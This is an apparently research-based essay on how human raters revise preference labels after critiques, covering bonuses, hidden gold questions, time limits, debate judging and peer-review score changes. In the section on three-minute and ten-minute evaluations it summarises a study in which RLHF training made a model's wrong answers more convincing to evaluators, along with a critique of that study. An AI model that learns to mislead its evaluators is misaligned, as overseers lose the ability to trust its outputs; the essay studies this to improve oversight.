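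Without first judgements, we can't calculate how the bonus affected the rates of beneficial and harmful revisions. The two assisted groups with a bonus also worked a week later than the groups without one.

### Two experiments in which higher stakes helped

Higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI in a maze task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked 114 people from Prolific to find the true exit among four in large, difficult mazes, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Each person earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong suggestions less often in the 50-cent half, with an estimated difference of 0.93 (95% credible interval 0.41 to 1.46). If the scale is log-odds, as the results suggest, the odds of following a wrong suggestion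 were about two and a half times as high in the 1-cent half.

Each participant saw only about four wrong suggestions. The researchers paid everyone at both rates because people judge a sum of money against a reference point. But this may have exaggerated the effect, since 1 cent looks worse to someone who has just been earning 50. Most raters work at a single rate and have no such contrast.

Making the suggestions easier to check had a larger effect than multiplying the pay by 50. Half the participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, which let them see where a wrong path went through a wall. This reduced over-reliance by 2.47 on the same scale. In another of the team's experiments, a path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than a bare suggestion, presumably because following it took too much work. In the effort model, drawing the path lowers λ,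 whereas increasing the bonus raises γ. A critique that quotes the maximum dose and shows the multiplication is closer to the drawn path, while one that discusses dosing at length may be closer to the list of directions.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested monetary stakes with AI advice that was almost always wrong. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and could decline to answer. Half had access to an AI's answers. In the groups with stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The three experiments with stakes each involved more than 800 people.

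| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: advice on request | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: advice on request, with a reminder of the stakes at each question | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: advice shown automatically | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Having money at stake improved accuracy among people with AI advice in all three experiments. These analyses were exploratory, but the results were similar across three separate samples. Where participants had to request the advice, those with money at stake did so for about 4.5 to 5 of the six questions, compared with more than five for those without. In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically, so participants with money at stake couldn't avoid it and must have overridden it more often. This is an inference from group averages, because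 Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record what people would have answered before seeing the advice.

Even with this improvement, people in the fourth study who had advice and stakes got only about half as many answers right as people who never saw the AI. They answered 14% of questions correctly, declined 7% and got about 79% wrong. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, so they would have done better to decline every one.

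The most likely explanation is that people were overconfident in their answers. When Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in the second study, people with AI access and money at stake averaged 73.5 out of 100 but were right only 17% of the time. A rational person who believed an answer was 73.5% likely to be right would give it rather than decline.

### Why the results conflict

Effort was most useful in the maze task. Anyone can check a proposed exit by tracing the path, so a patient participant can identify a wrong suggestion with near certainty. In the film task, effort can't recover a detail that someone never noticed. In two of the three experiments, stakes didn't raise accuracy among people without the AI, which suggests that trying harder did little on its own. People with the AI probably improved because they stopped giving up answers they already knew.

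The fact-checkers were somewhere in between. They could search the web, and the bonus may have led them to search more carefully when they worked alone. But the full write-up already contained search results, quotations and reasoning, so a rater who saw it could reasonably have believed that somebody had done the checking and that repeating it would add little. If so, a larger bonus wouldn't have helped much. Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

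People who become more suspicious of all advice will nearly always gain if the advice is almost always wrong, but if most of it is right, they will also reject good advice. Both of Holstein and colleagues' bonuses reduced acceptance of the AI's advice, not only on photographs where people were stronger but also on those where the AI was. The film experiments can't show how much good advice people would have rejected, because they included hardly any.

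A much larger experiment on reasoning suggests that small payments don't explain the null results. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi and offered them a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The students spent about 40% longer on each task when the bonus was large, but their performance improved significantly on only one of six tasks, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Error rates with the large bonus still ranged from 40% to 90%.

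One of the tasks on which performance didn't improve resembles what a rater must do with a critique. Students read that 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, that 80% of those with cancer test positive, and that 9.6% of those without it also test positive. They then estimated the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, which is about 8%. People tend to answer far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. A rater makes the same mistake by giving way to a plausible objection without considering how likely the first label was to be right. People who don't know how to combine the initial probability with the new evidence will spend longer on the wrong calculation if they are paid more.

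Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students with a background in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, the respondents expected performance to improve by 25% between no pay and standard pay, and by another 25% between standard and very high pay. People planning a bonus scheme may be similarly optimistic. However, the Nairobi tasks involved no advice, and effort alone is more likely to help someone look up a fact than see a problem in a new way. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on higher pay where raters lack the relevant skill, but it could still help where they only lack a reason to look something up.

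The fact-checking experiment deserves the most weight for preference labels that depend on facts, because its raters judged real chatbot output and their pay depended on gold labels. Maze tasks resemble the easiest case, in which anyone can confirm the error that a critique points out.

### Hidden gold questions

A project usually can't pay for accuracy on every label, because it would need a gold label for each and would then have no reason to hire raters. It can hide a few gold questions among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) modelled this arrangement for preference labels in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. In their model, the employer can't see how hard a rater works, so it estimates the rater's commitment from the gold questions and adds a bonus to the base fee if the estimate passes a test.

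In one version of their model, a rater gives careful attention to a share θ of the pairs and flips a coin for the rest. (This θ has nothing to do with the bonus in Holstein and colleagues' model.) If careful raters choose answer A with probability p\*, this rater chooses it with probability

θ·p\* + (1 − θ)/2

On 20 pairs where p\* is 95%, a fully attentive rater would choose A about 19 times and one choosing at random about 10 times, so the two are easy to tell apart. If p\* were 60%, the expected counts would be 12 and 10, and chance could easily hide the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend gold questions with highly certain answers. They also recommend that gold questions have the same format as ordinary ones, since a rater who can recognise the gold questions can make an effort only on those.

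Adding gold questions helps less than standard statistics would suggest. In an ordinary test, the chance of confusing two fixed levels of commitment falls exponentially with the number of questions, n. But raters adjust their effort to the test, and in the model the employer's loss shrinks only at a rate of 1/√(n log n). Going from ten gold questions to 100 would therefore cut the loss by a factor of about 4.5. Liu and colleagues also ran experiments on Prolific, in which gold questions revealed raters' behaviour better than instructed checks, which tell people which option to select to show they are reading. Gold questions are therefore better at detecting inattention, but the experiments don't show that paying raters for accuracy on them improves revisions.

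Gold labels must be certain, which limits what a bonus for matching them can reward. When almost every careful rater agrees on a pair, raters usually don't need a critique to judge it. A rater can match the gold labels on such pairs by reading attentively and still yield to every persuasive argument on the difficult ones. To reward good revision, a project would need gold questions that come with critiques, some of them misleading, and that have answers the project is certain of but the rater doesn't find obvious. The dosage example qualifies, because a prescribing guide settles it but many raters would have to look it up.

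The project must also decide which label to pay for. If it pays only for the final label, raters have little reason to take care over the first. Paying for both avoids this but may encourage hedging. Bo and colleagues paid for both, with a bonus of up to 20% of the participation fee, but they made every participant the same offer, so their experiment doesn't show what effect the bonus had. Paying for improvement would be worse than either approach, because a rater could enter a wrong label on purpose and then be paid for correcting it.

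### When the gold labels are wrong or predictable

A bonus of this kind pays raters for matching the key, which is the same as paying for accuracy only if the key is right. Suppose a share g of the gold labels is wrong, at random, and a rater is right with probability a. With two possible answers, the rater matches the key with probability

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g

If 10% of the gold labels are randomly wrong, a rater who improves from 70% to 90% accuracy goes from matching 66% of the labels to matching 82%, and so receives credit for only 16 points of a 20-point improvement. Random errors in the gold labels weaken the incentive but don't reverse it. They also make a fixed threshold harder to reach. With the same error rate, a rater needs 87.5% accuracy to match 80% of the gold labels.

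Predictable errors in the key do more damage. Suppose the people who wrote the key tended to prefer warm, fluent answers, and so marked the answer with the children's overdose as better. A pharmacist might be 95% sure that the curt answer is right but think there is a 70% chance that the warm one is marked correct. The pharmacist would then expect a 70% chance of being paid for choosing the warm answer and only a 30% chance for answering honestly. A larger bonus makes this worse because it increases the reward for predicting the key but not for being right. Domain experts can lose the most when non-experts write the key, because the two groups sometimes prefer opposite answers, as Jha found.

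A gold key that contains common mistakes is particularly harmful to revision. A critique is most valuable when it exposes a mistake that nearly everyone makes, including the people who wrote the key. If a rater accepts that critique and corrects the label, the bonus scheme counts the correction as an error. A rater who gets feedback on enough of these cases will learn to ignore the critiques that would have improved the labels most. If the project measures revisions against the same key, the revisions will appear to be getting better.

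Raters can also learn to side with the critic without reading closely. If the critic is right on 80% of the gold questions, a rater who always agrees with it will match about 80% of the gold labels, which is enough to meet the bar that Jain and colleagues set. Making the critic wrong on half the gold questions removes this shortcut, but it also teaches raters that the critic's objections are uninformative. If the critic is right on 90% of ordinary pairs, and equally reliable whichever answer is right, it is nine times as likely to object when the rater is wrong as when the rater is right. Raters who have learned from the gold questions to disregard its objections will reject many correct ones on the pairs that go into the training data.

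## Does more time make revisions better?

A project can give its raters more time without changing whom it hires or what it pays for a correct label. "More time" can mean a higher time limit, more time actually spent, or a longer delay between the first judgement and the critique. The delay lasts seconds if the critique appears as soon as the rater chooses, and weeks if the project sends old labels back for review. The project sets the limit and the delay, but raters decide how much of the limit to use, so raising it from five minutes to ten has no effect on a rater who always finishes in two.

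### Why time spent is a poor guide

To learn how a longer time limit affects accuracy, researchers have to assign limits at random, because the correlation between time spent and accuracy can mislead in either direction. Suppose a rater spends one minute on each easy pair and gets 95% right, and four minutes on each hard pair and gets 65% right. The slower labels are less accurate, but the extra time may still have helped, because the rater might have got only 55% of the hard pairs right in one minute. Conversely, if careful raters are both slower and more accurate than careless ones, accuracy rises with time spent, but a longer limit won't make the careless raters careful.

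Data on revisions have the same problem. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined decisions in which an AI's suggestion contradicted a participant's first choice. Participants switched 42.9% of the time, and were 18% less likely to switch with each doubling of the time they had spent on the first choice. They may have become more attached to choices they had spent longer on, or the extra time may have led to better choices that were worth keeping.

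Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, measured separately whether people rejected wrong advice and whether they accepted right advice. Fifty-two people diagnosed imaginary creatures from images, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. In the group with a small bonus, people switched answers less often when they took longer to decide, whether the AI was right or wrong. When a decision took one standard deviation longer, the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice were about three times as high, and the odds of giving up a wrong answer for right advice were about 40% lower.

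Another group was offered three times the bonus and told that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer on average but followed wrong advice more often. Johnson concludes that the longer they deliberated, the more they deferred to wrong advice. However, the published estimates imply that time spent was almost unrelated to whether this group kept its right answers.

### Hurrying people who have advice

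In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) assigned time pressure at random. Participants recruited through Prolific prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms, with all the information they needed on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine earned one point and an acceptable one earned half a point. Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as giving the AI's answer when it was not the best.

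In the main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to treat as many aliens as they could. Some saw two timers, one for the session and one that recommended a maximum of 60 seconds per alien, with 20 seconds to reconsider if advice came after a first answer. The timers created pressure, but nothing happened when the recommended time ran out.

| | Seconds per alien: no timers / timers | Average score: no timers / timers | Over-reliance: no timers / timers |
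|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 86 / 44 | 66% / 51% | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 76 / 41 | 77% / 74% | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 / 55 | 79% / 76% | 36% / 44% |

When the advice came with the puzzle, the timers increased over-reliance by 18 percentage points, a significant change. When people had to answer first, the increase was eight points, which could be chance. The experiment doesn't establish that answering first protects people from the effects of hurry, because the two increases differ by only ten points, with a standard error of about 8.5. But among hurried people, over-reliance was significantly lower when they had answered first.

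The timers lowered scores by 15 points for people without advice but by only three for people with it. People under time pressure followed the AI more, and this did little harm to their scores because its answer was usually good. A project that measured only final accuracy could therefore miss a large drop in how carefully its raters check. We also can't calculate b and h from the scores, because Swaroop and colleagues counted how often final answers matched bad advice, including when the participant had made the same mistake alone.

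In an earlier experiment, 159 people solved puzzles shown with advice, alternating between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. How much they over-relied on the advice didn't differ significantly between the two, possibly because people who had worked under a timer kept up much the same pace after it disappeared. Raters who have learned to hurry may likewise not slow down when a project relaxes its time limit.

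### Individual differences

Each person's over-reliance on the AI was fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into a more over-reliant half and a less over-reliant half, and a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. The less over-reliant half generally did better with the AI than either unaided people or the AI alone, while the other half did not. Personality questionnaires didn't significantly predict who would over-rely, so a project would have to observe raters at work to identify those who do.

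Making people answer before they saw advice seemed to help mainly those who over-relied on it. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 55% when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after a first answer. Less over-reliant people scored about the same either way, but were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. This was an exploratory analysis of a subset of the data, but it suggests that a compulsory pause may be worth the extra time for only some raters.

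### Which part of the decision is hurried

The timers in these experiments limited both the first answer and the revision. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) limited the time for each phase separately, using a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task.

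*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, suggests that hurried people stay close to whichever judgement came first, which would explain both sets of results. They over-rely on the AI's answer if it came first and keep their own if they had already formed one. A tight time limit on reading a critique should therefore make raters miss good objections as well as resist bad ones, lowering both b and h. Whether accuracy rises or falls then depends on the break-even condition.

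In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts relied on the AI significantly more under time pressure, even though they had already made their own estimates. This seems to contradict the explanation above, but the delay may account for it. After two weeks the experts had probably forgotten their estimates, so the AI's number was effectively the first they saw.

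Experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI in about 7% of cases. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) analyses confirmation bias in this experiment and finds that experts adhered more closely to the AI when it matched their own mistaken first estimate. Time pressure appeared to weaken this tendency, as we'd expect if hurried experts focused more on the AI's estimate than on their own.

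None of these experiments varied only the delay between the first label and its revision. A long delay probably makes raters less attached to their first label, so they would be more willing to correct a wrong label but also easier to talk out of a right one. It also adds ordinary inconsistency, which the doctors studied by Yi and colleagues showed after three months. A project that sends old labels back for review could reduce both problems by showing raters the reasons they originally gave.

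### Three minutes with a story, ten with a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied evaluators who had little time for difficult material. Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork had three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about long stories. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 15 minutes of reading. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

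The evaluators judged answers from models before and after RLHF. The training barely improved the answers, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. Evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions and from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs. They put in no less effort after the training, using the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

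Wen and colleagues varied the model and not the time allowed, so their results don't measure the effect of more time, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that raters need it. The results show that a fixed amount of time can become less adequate as a model's answers become more persuasive. They don't show how many of the errors evaluators would have caught with twenty minutes per story.

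Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training would produce such a model. They found that the reward model for the reading task had no access to the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The training code also cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three set-ups.

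*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the criticism, includes a reply from the original team, which explains that it withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. That defends one of the choices but doesn't make the set-up typical of RLHF. However, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations. Their criticism is about how the models came to be misleading, and it doesn't challenge the finding that evaluators with three to ten minutes approved more of those models' wrong answers.

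### Fifty minutes with a piece of code

The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues took far longer, a median of about 50 minutes per example. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They still missed many deliberately inserted bugs that OpenAI's critic model CriticGPT caught.

McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why contractors missed bugs. The most important was that they made fewer comments than the model. They also sometimes lacked the relevant knowledge, for example of a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot. Nobody varied the time allowed, so we don't know what two hours would have achieved. But extra time makes up for missing knowledge only if the reviewer realises there is something to look up.

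A critique can point the reviewer to a flaw. When contractors started from a draft containing the model's comments, they often kept or deleted comments but less often added their own. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, because the contractors filtered out only some of the model's mistakes.

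The team also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When the critic found a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

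Selection probably explains part of that gap, since reviewers saw only answers the critic had objected to. There were also no gold labels, so some downgrades may have been mistakes. Still, the result suggests that critiques can reveal problems that a second look alone would miss.

### Charging judges for another round

Instead of setting a limit, a project can put a price on time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did this with judges who had to choose between two answers about a story they couldn't read. Human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, argued for opposite answers and could quote short extracts. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

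S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The judges competed on a leaderboard but earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so they paid for extra rounds in points, not money.

A judge who is 90% sure, and is right 90% of the time at that confidence, can expect a score of −0.47 before the penalty for rounds. At 92%, the expected score is −0.40. A round that moves the judge from 90% to 92% therefore adds about 0.07 points, more than the 0.05 deducted for it. Moving from 50% to 60% adds only about 0.03, so a judge who expects no larger gain than that should stop.

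Judges of debates were right 84% of the time and took 2.7 rounds on average. In consultancies, where a human adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were right 74% of the time and took 4.0 rounds. The extra rounds didn't necessarily lower accuracy, because judges chose when to stop and probably went on longer when they were confused.

The gain per round is more informative. The logarithm in the score measures information in bits, where one bit is the difference between an even guess and certainty of the right answer. Debates gave judges an average of 0.09 bits per round, more than the penalty for each round, while consultancies gave them 0.01. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who declared the answers equally likely and stopped at once would have scored −1, so judges in consultancies would have done better, on average, not to consult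 the adviser.

Some judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either debater could rebut the other. In another 8%, they had stopped immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations, which would give the other side a chance to reply. The error analysis covered only incorrect judgements, so it can't show whether early stopping was less common among correct ones.

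### When more time helps

More time helps most when the rater has something to check the critique against. Michael and colleagues chose questions that most readers had got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, but that every reader without a time limit had got right. Choosing questions this way exaggerates how much time helps on average, but the results show that time can be decisive when the answer is in a text that the rater can search. The alien puzzles, which people could solve from the rules on the screen, also became easier with more time.

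The judges in consultancies had no such text. They could ask more questions, but the answers came from the adviser whose honesty they were trying to assess. A crowdworker who reads the dosage critique without a prescribing guide is in a similar position, and could spend an hour rereading the argument without learning whether 15 mg per kilogram is the limit for one dose or for a day. With the guide open, checking should take a few minutes, so a 30-second limit could prevent it, but raising the limit from ten minutes to an hour wouldn't help.

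Raters also need a reason to use the extra time. A longer limit doesn't make checking easier, and pay per label can reduce the hourly earnings of raters who check. At 50 cents a label, a rater who takes two minutes per label earns $15 an hour, and one who takes five minutes earns $6. Hourly pay removes that loss but doesn't ensure that raters check. An incentive isn't enough on its own either, since the bonus in Jain and colleagues' study made raters slower but not significantly more accurate overall.

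A project can test its time limit by giving a random half of its raters twice as long to read critiques on pairs with gold labels. If the limit was preventing useful checks, b should rise, h should fall, or both. If raters with the longer limit take no more time than before, the limit wasn't stopping them from checking.

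## What counts as a good revision when there is no answer key?

We can use gold labels to check which of two paracetamol doses is safe, but not which of two accurate answers reads better. Many preference judgements involve both kinds of question, so we have to know what the critique was about before we can tell whether a rater was right to change a label.

| What the critique attacks | Example | What it could legitimately change |
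|---|---|---|
| A factual error | Answer A recommends 480 mg for a small child | The rater's belief about the dose, and usually the label |
| A missed instruction | The user asked for a vegetarian recipe and answer A uses chicken stock | The rater's belief about whether answer A did what the user asked |
| Length | Answer A takes 400 words and answer B takes 80 | What the rater has noticed about the extra words, but not a liking for short answers |
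| A moral fault | Answer A helps the user make an elderly parent feel guilty about keeping their house | The rater's view of who is harmed, or of how the case compares with others |

A missed instruction is nearly as easy to check as a fact, because the rater can compare the answer with the request. How much the lapse matters is less clear, particularly if the other answer also has faults. A critic who comments on length can point out that the longer answer repeats itself, or that it contains a warning the user needs, but can't show that the rater is wrong to like short answers. A critic who objects on moral grounds may bring in a fact, such as the parent's wish to stay in the house, or remind the rater that they condemned the same tactic in an earlier pair. Two raters who accept all of this may still disagree.

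### Three roles for a rater

How a rater should respond to such a critique also depends on why the developer wants the rater's judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to examine. In the evidence role, they provide evidence about something independent of the developer, such as a fact or a community's beliefs. In the authority role, their decision counts because they are a randomly chosen, representative group to which the developer has agreed to defer. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature.

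Coyne applies these roles to how developers select, instruct and check raters, but they also imply different standards for revising a label. In the extension role, a good revision brings the label closer to what the developer would have chosen. The rater has a strong reason to switch if a critique quotes the project's guidelines, but not if it argues that the guidelines are wrong, although the rater might pass that argument on. Even for questions of taste, the developer can create an answer key by judging a sample of pairs. This means b and h still apply, and paying raters to match gold labels makes sense. Coyne places OpenAI's early work on InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters partly for agreement with them.

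When raters supply evidence about a fact, the standard from earlier sections applies. When they supply evidence about a community's views, the standard depends on their task. A rater who is asked to predict what most people would find offensive should revise if the critique contains information about most people. But if the rater is one member of a representative sample, their own reaction is the evidence, and researchers should keep the first label because a critique can make that reaction less representative. Suppose 60% of a community would find a reply offensive, and 60 of 100 representative raters say so. They then read that the offending phrase comes from a popular song, and 20 of them change their minds. Each may have had a good reason, but the labels now put the share of the community that would take offence at 40%, which is wrong unless the community has read the critique too.

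When raters have the authority to decide which answer is better, there is no independent answer for them to match, so a good revision is one they make freely after considering the arguments. Raters can hear arguments before they decide, as legislators do before they vote. But a developer that shows critiques only of the answers it dislikes is steering the raters it claims to defer to. Coyne makes a similar objection to developers who treat raters as an authority but select those who agree with them or overrule those who don't.

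One pair of answers can involve several roles. Coyne recommends the evidence role for medication doses and offensiveness, but mainly the extension role for tone, because the developer has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Coyne leaves it to raters with authority to decide whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. A critique that proved who won wouldn't settle that question. Coyne therefore suggests collecting separate labels for separate qualities, so that a critique of the dose could change the accuracy label without changing the tone label.

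Unclear instructions make revisions hard to interpret. Coyne points out that a rater deciding whether an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Two such raters could respond to the same critique in opposite ways, and each could be right about the task as they understood it.

### Labels that aren't firm preferences

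All three roles assume that the rater had a judgement to revise. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when somebody else reverses their choice. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For ten of the pairs, they then saw one answer on its own and explained why they had preferred it. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected, presented as their choice.

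Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). All 18 objections came from 11 people, who let the other 26 of their 44 swaps pass. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown wasn't the one they had selected. Nine people who had raised no objection described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some participants wrote justifications that drew on the answer they had really chosen. Many choices may also have been too close to remember, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Wu also didn't ask people to choose again,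 so we don't know how many would have changed their label. But the experiment shows that raters can give reasons for a choice they never made, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that a revision was sincere.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for raters who had scored the same material more than once. One rater gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no view to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. In one of those 14 cases, a rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another,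 perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreadings or similar failures of measurement, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Preference labels may be more consistent than this, since a rater whose scores vary by 15 points can still choose the same winner every time.

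Whether changing such a label counts as revision depends on the question and on what preference the rater had. If the question is factual, the label is right or wrong even if the rater guessed, and a sound critique can correct it. If the question is one of taste and the rater had no preference, there is nothing to correct, and the critique creates a preference. If the rater had a constructed preference, a critique gives them a reason to revise it when it raises something they had missed, but not when it only makes a familiar consideration more prominent for a few minutes.

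Critique can create preferences that raters didn't have before, and these can distort a reward model. Suppose raters who don't care about length compare a long and a short version of each of 100 answers, and choose each version half the time. The Bradley–Terry formula would then give both versions the same score. Now suppose a critic always argues for the longer version and changes 30 of the 50 labels that favoured the short one. 80% of the labels then favour length, and the model learns a score gap of about 1.4 that comes entirely from the critic. If raters were allowed to declare a tie, they could report that they have no preference.

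Developers may not notice changes like these. When Wu reversed a random 10% of a dataset's labels, a small reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of labels with the narrowest gap in scores nearly destroyed what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the widest gap left most of it intact. Raters without firm preferences would reverse only some of the labels on close pairs, so the damage should be smaller than in Wu's test, unless a critic pushes them all in one direction.

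### Why peer reviewers change their scores

Peer reviewers at scientific conferences are experts who score papers without an answer key and can revise their scores after reading the authors' reply and the other reviews. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared reviewers' first and final scores at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In 2024, 81% of scores stayed the same, 17% rose and 1% fell. In 2025, 75% stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell.

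Reviewers for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, changed their scores somewhat more often. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) found changes in 29.7% of 3,006 reviews, mostly by half a point. The scoring scale may explain part of the difference. An ICLR reviewer could give only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so a slight change of mind might not have altered the score. Of the half-point changes at EMNLP, 66% crossed a boundary that could affect the recommendation. This may mean that reviewers revise when it matters, or that many papers start near those boundaries.

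At ICLR, score increases outnumbered decreases by 13 to 1 in 2024 and 17 to 1 in 2025. Random changes of mind would have produced a more even split. One reason for the imbalance is that authors argue only for their own paper, as a consultant argues for one answer. They can also improve the paper during the discussion, so a higher score may be right for the new version. A less defensible reason is courtesy, since a reviewer may feel they owe the authors something after a long and grateful reply.

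Kargaran and colleagues found some signs that evidence persuaded reviewers. Scores were more likely to rise after replies that supported a clarification with evidence, and more likely to stay the same after vague ones. But replies that merely agreed or disagreed with the reviewer were associated with rises almost as strongly as those with evidence. These associations were imprecise, and the analysis can't show what caused a change. About 72% of the 2025 reviewers who raised their overall score left every other score unchanged, including soundness. If a reply had convinced them that the method was sound, we might expect the soundness score to rise too, though busy reviewers may update only the score that decides whether the paper is accepted.

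Reviewers may also have changed their scores to conform. The strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's own initial score and the scores of the other reviewers, and disagreement between reviewers fell by 9% to 10%. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, found a similar pattern at an earlier conference, ACL 2018, where the authors' replies had only a small influence. Neither result proves conformity. The only reviewer who dislikes a paper is more likely than usual to have missed something, and the other reviews may explain what. A good paper also earns higher scores from the other reviewers and gives its authors better material for a reply.

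Experiments can separate these explanations better. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites one in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing the scores of other reviewers, who were fictitious. A score contains no argument, so these reviewers were probably deferring to other people's opinions, which can be sensible when the others are real and have judged independently. The paper also cites a randomised trial at the ICML conference that found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions.

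Their own experiment suggests that experts can revise fully when the new evidence is clear. They recruited 108 researchers to review an invented paper. One group saw a results chart that had frozen at an early frame, in which the paper's method barely beat the baseline (2.23 against 2.21 on a five-point scale). After these reviewers gave their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical fault and showed them the complete chart, in which the method reached 2.63. A control group saw the complete chart from the start. The first group initially scored the paper's evaluation lower than the control group did, but its revised scores didn't differ detectably from the control group's. The initial difference in overall scores was small, so the experiment could have missed a modest tendency to stick to the first score. Admitting a mistake was also unusually easy, because the reviewers could blame the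 faulty chart.

Reviewers can also improve their reasons without changing their verdict. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that commented privately on vague, mistaken or unprofessional remarks in randomly selected ICLR reviews. Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% rewrote their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. But after the submitting authors replied, 31.7% of reviewers selected for comments changed a score, about the same as the 30.6% of the others who did. The AI had commented on how reviewers put their objections, not on whether the paper was good, so there was no reason for the scores to change much.

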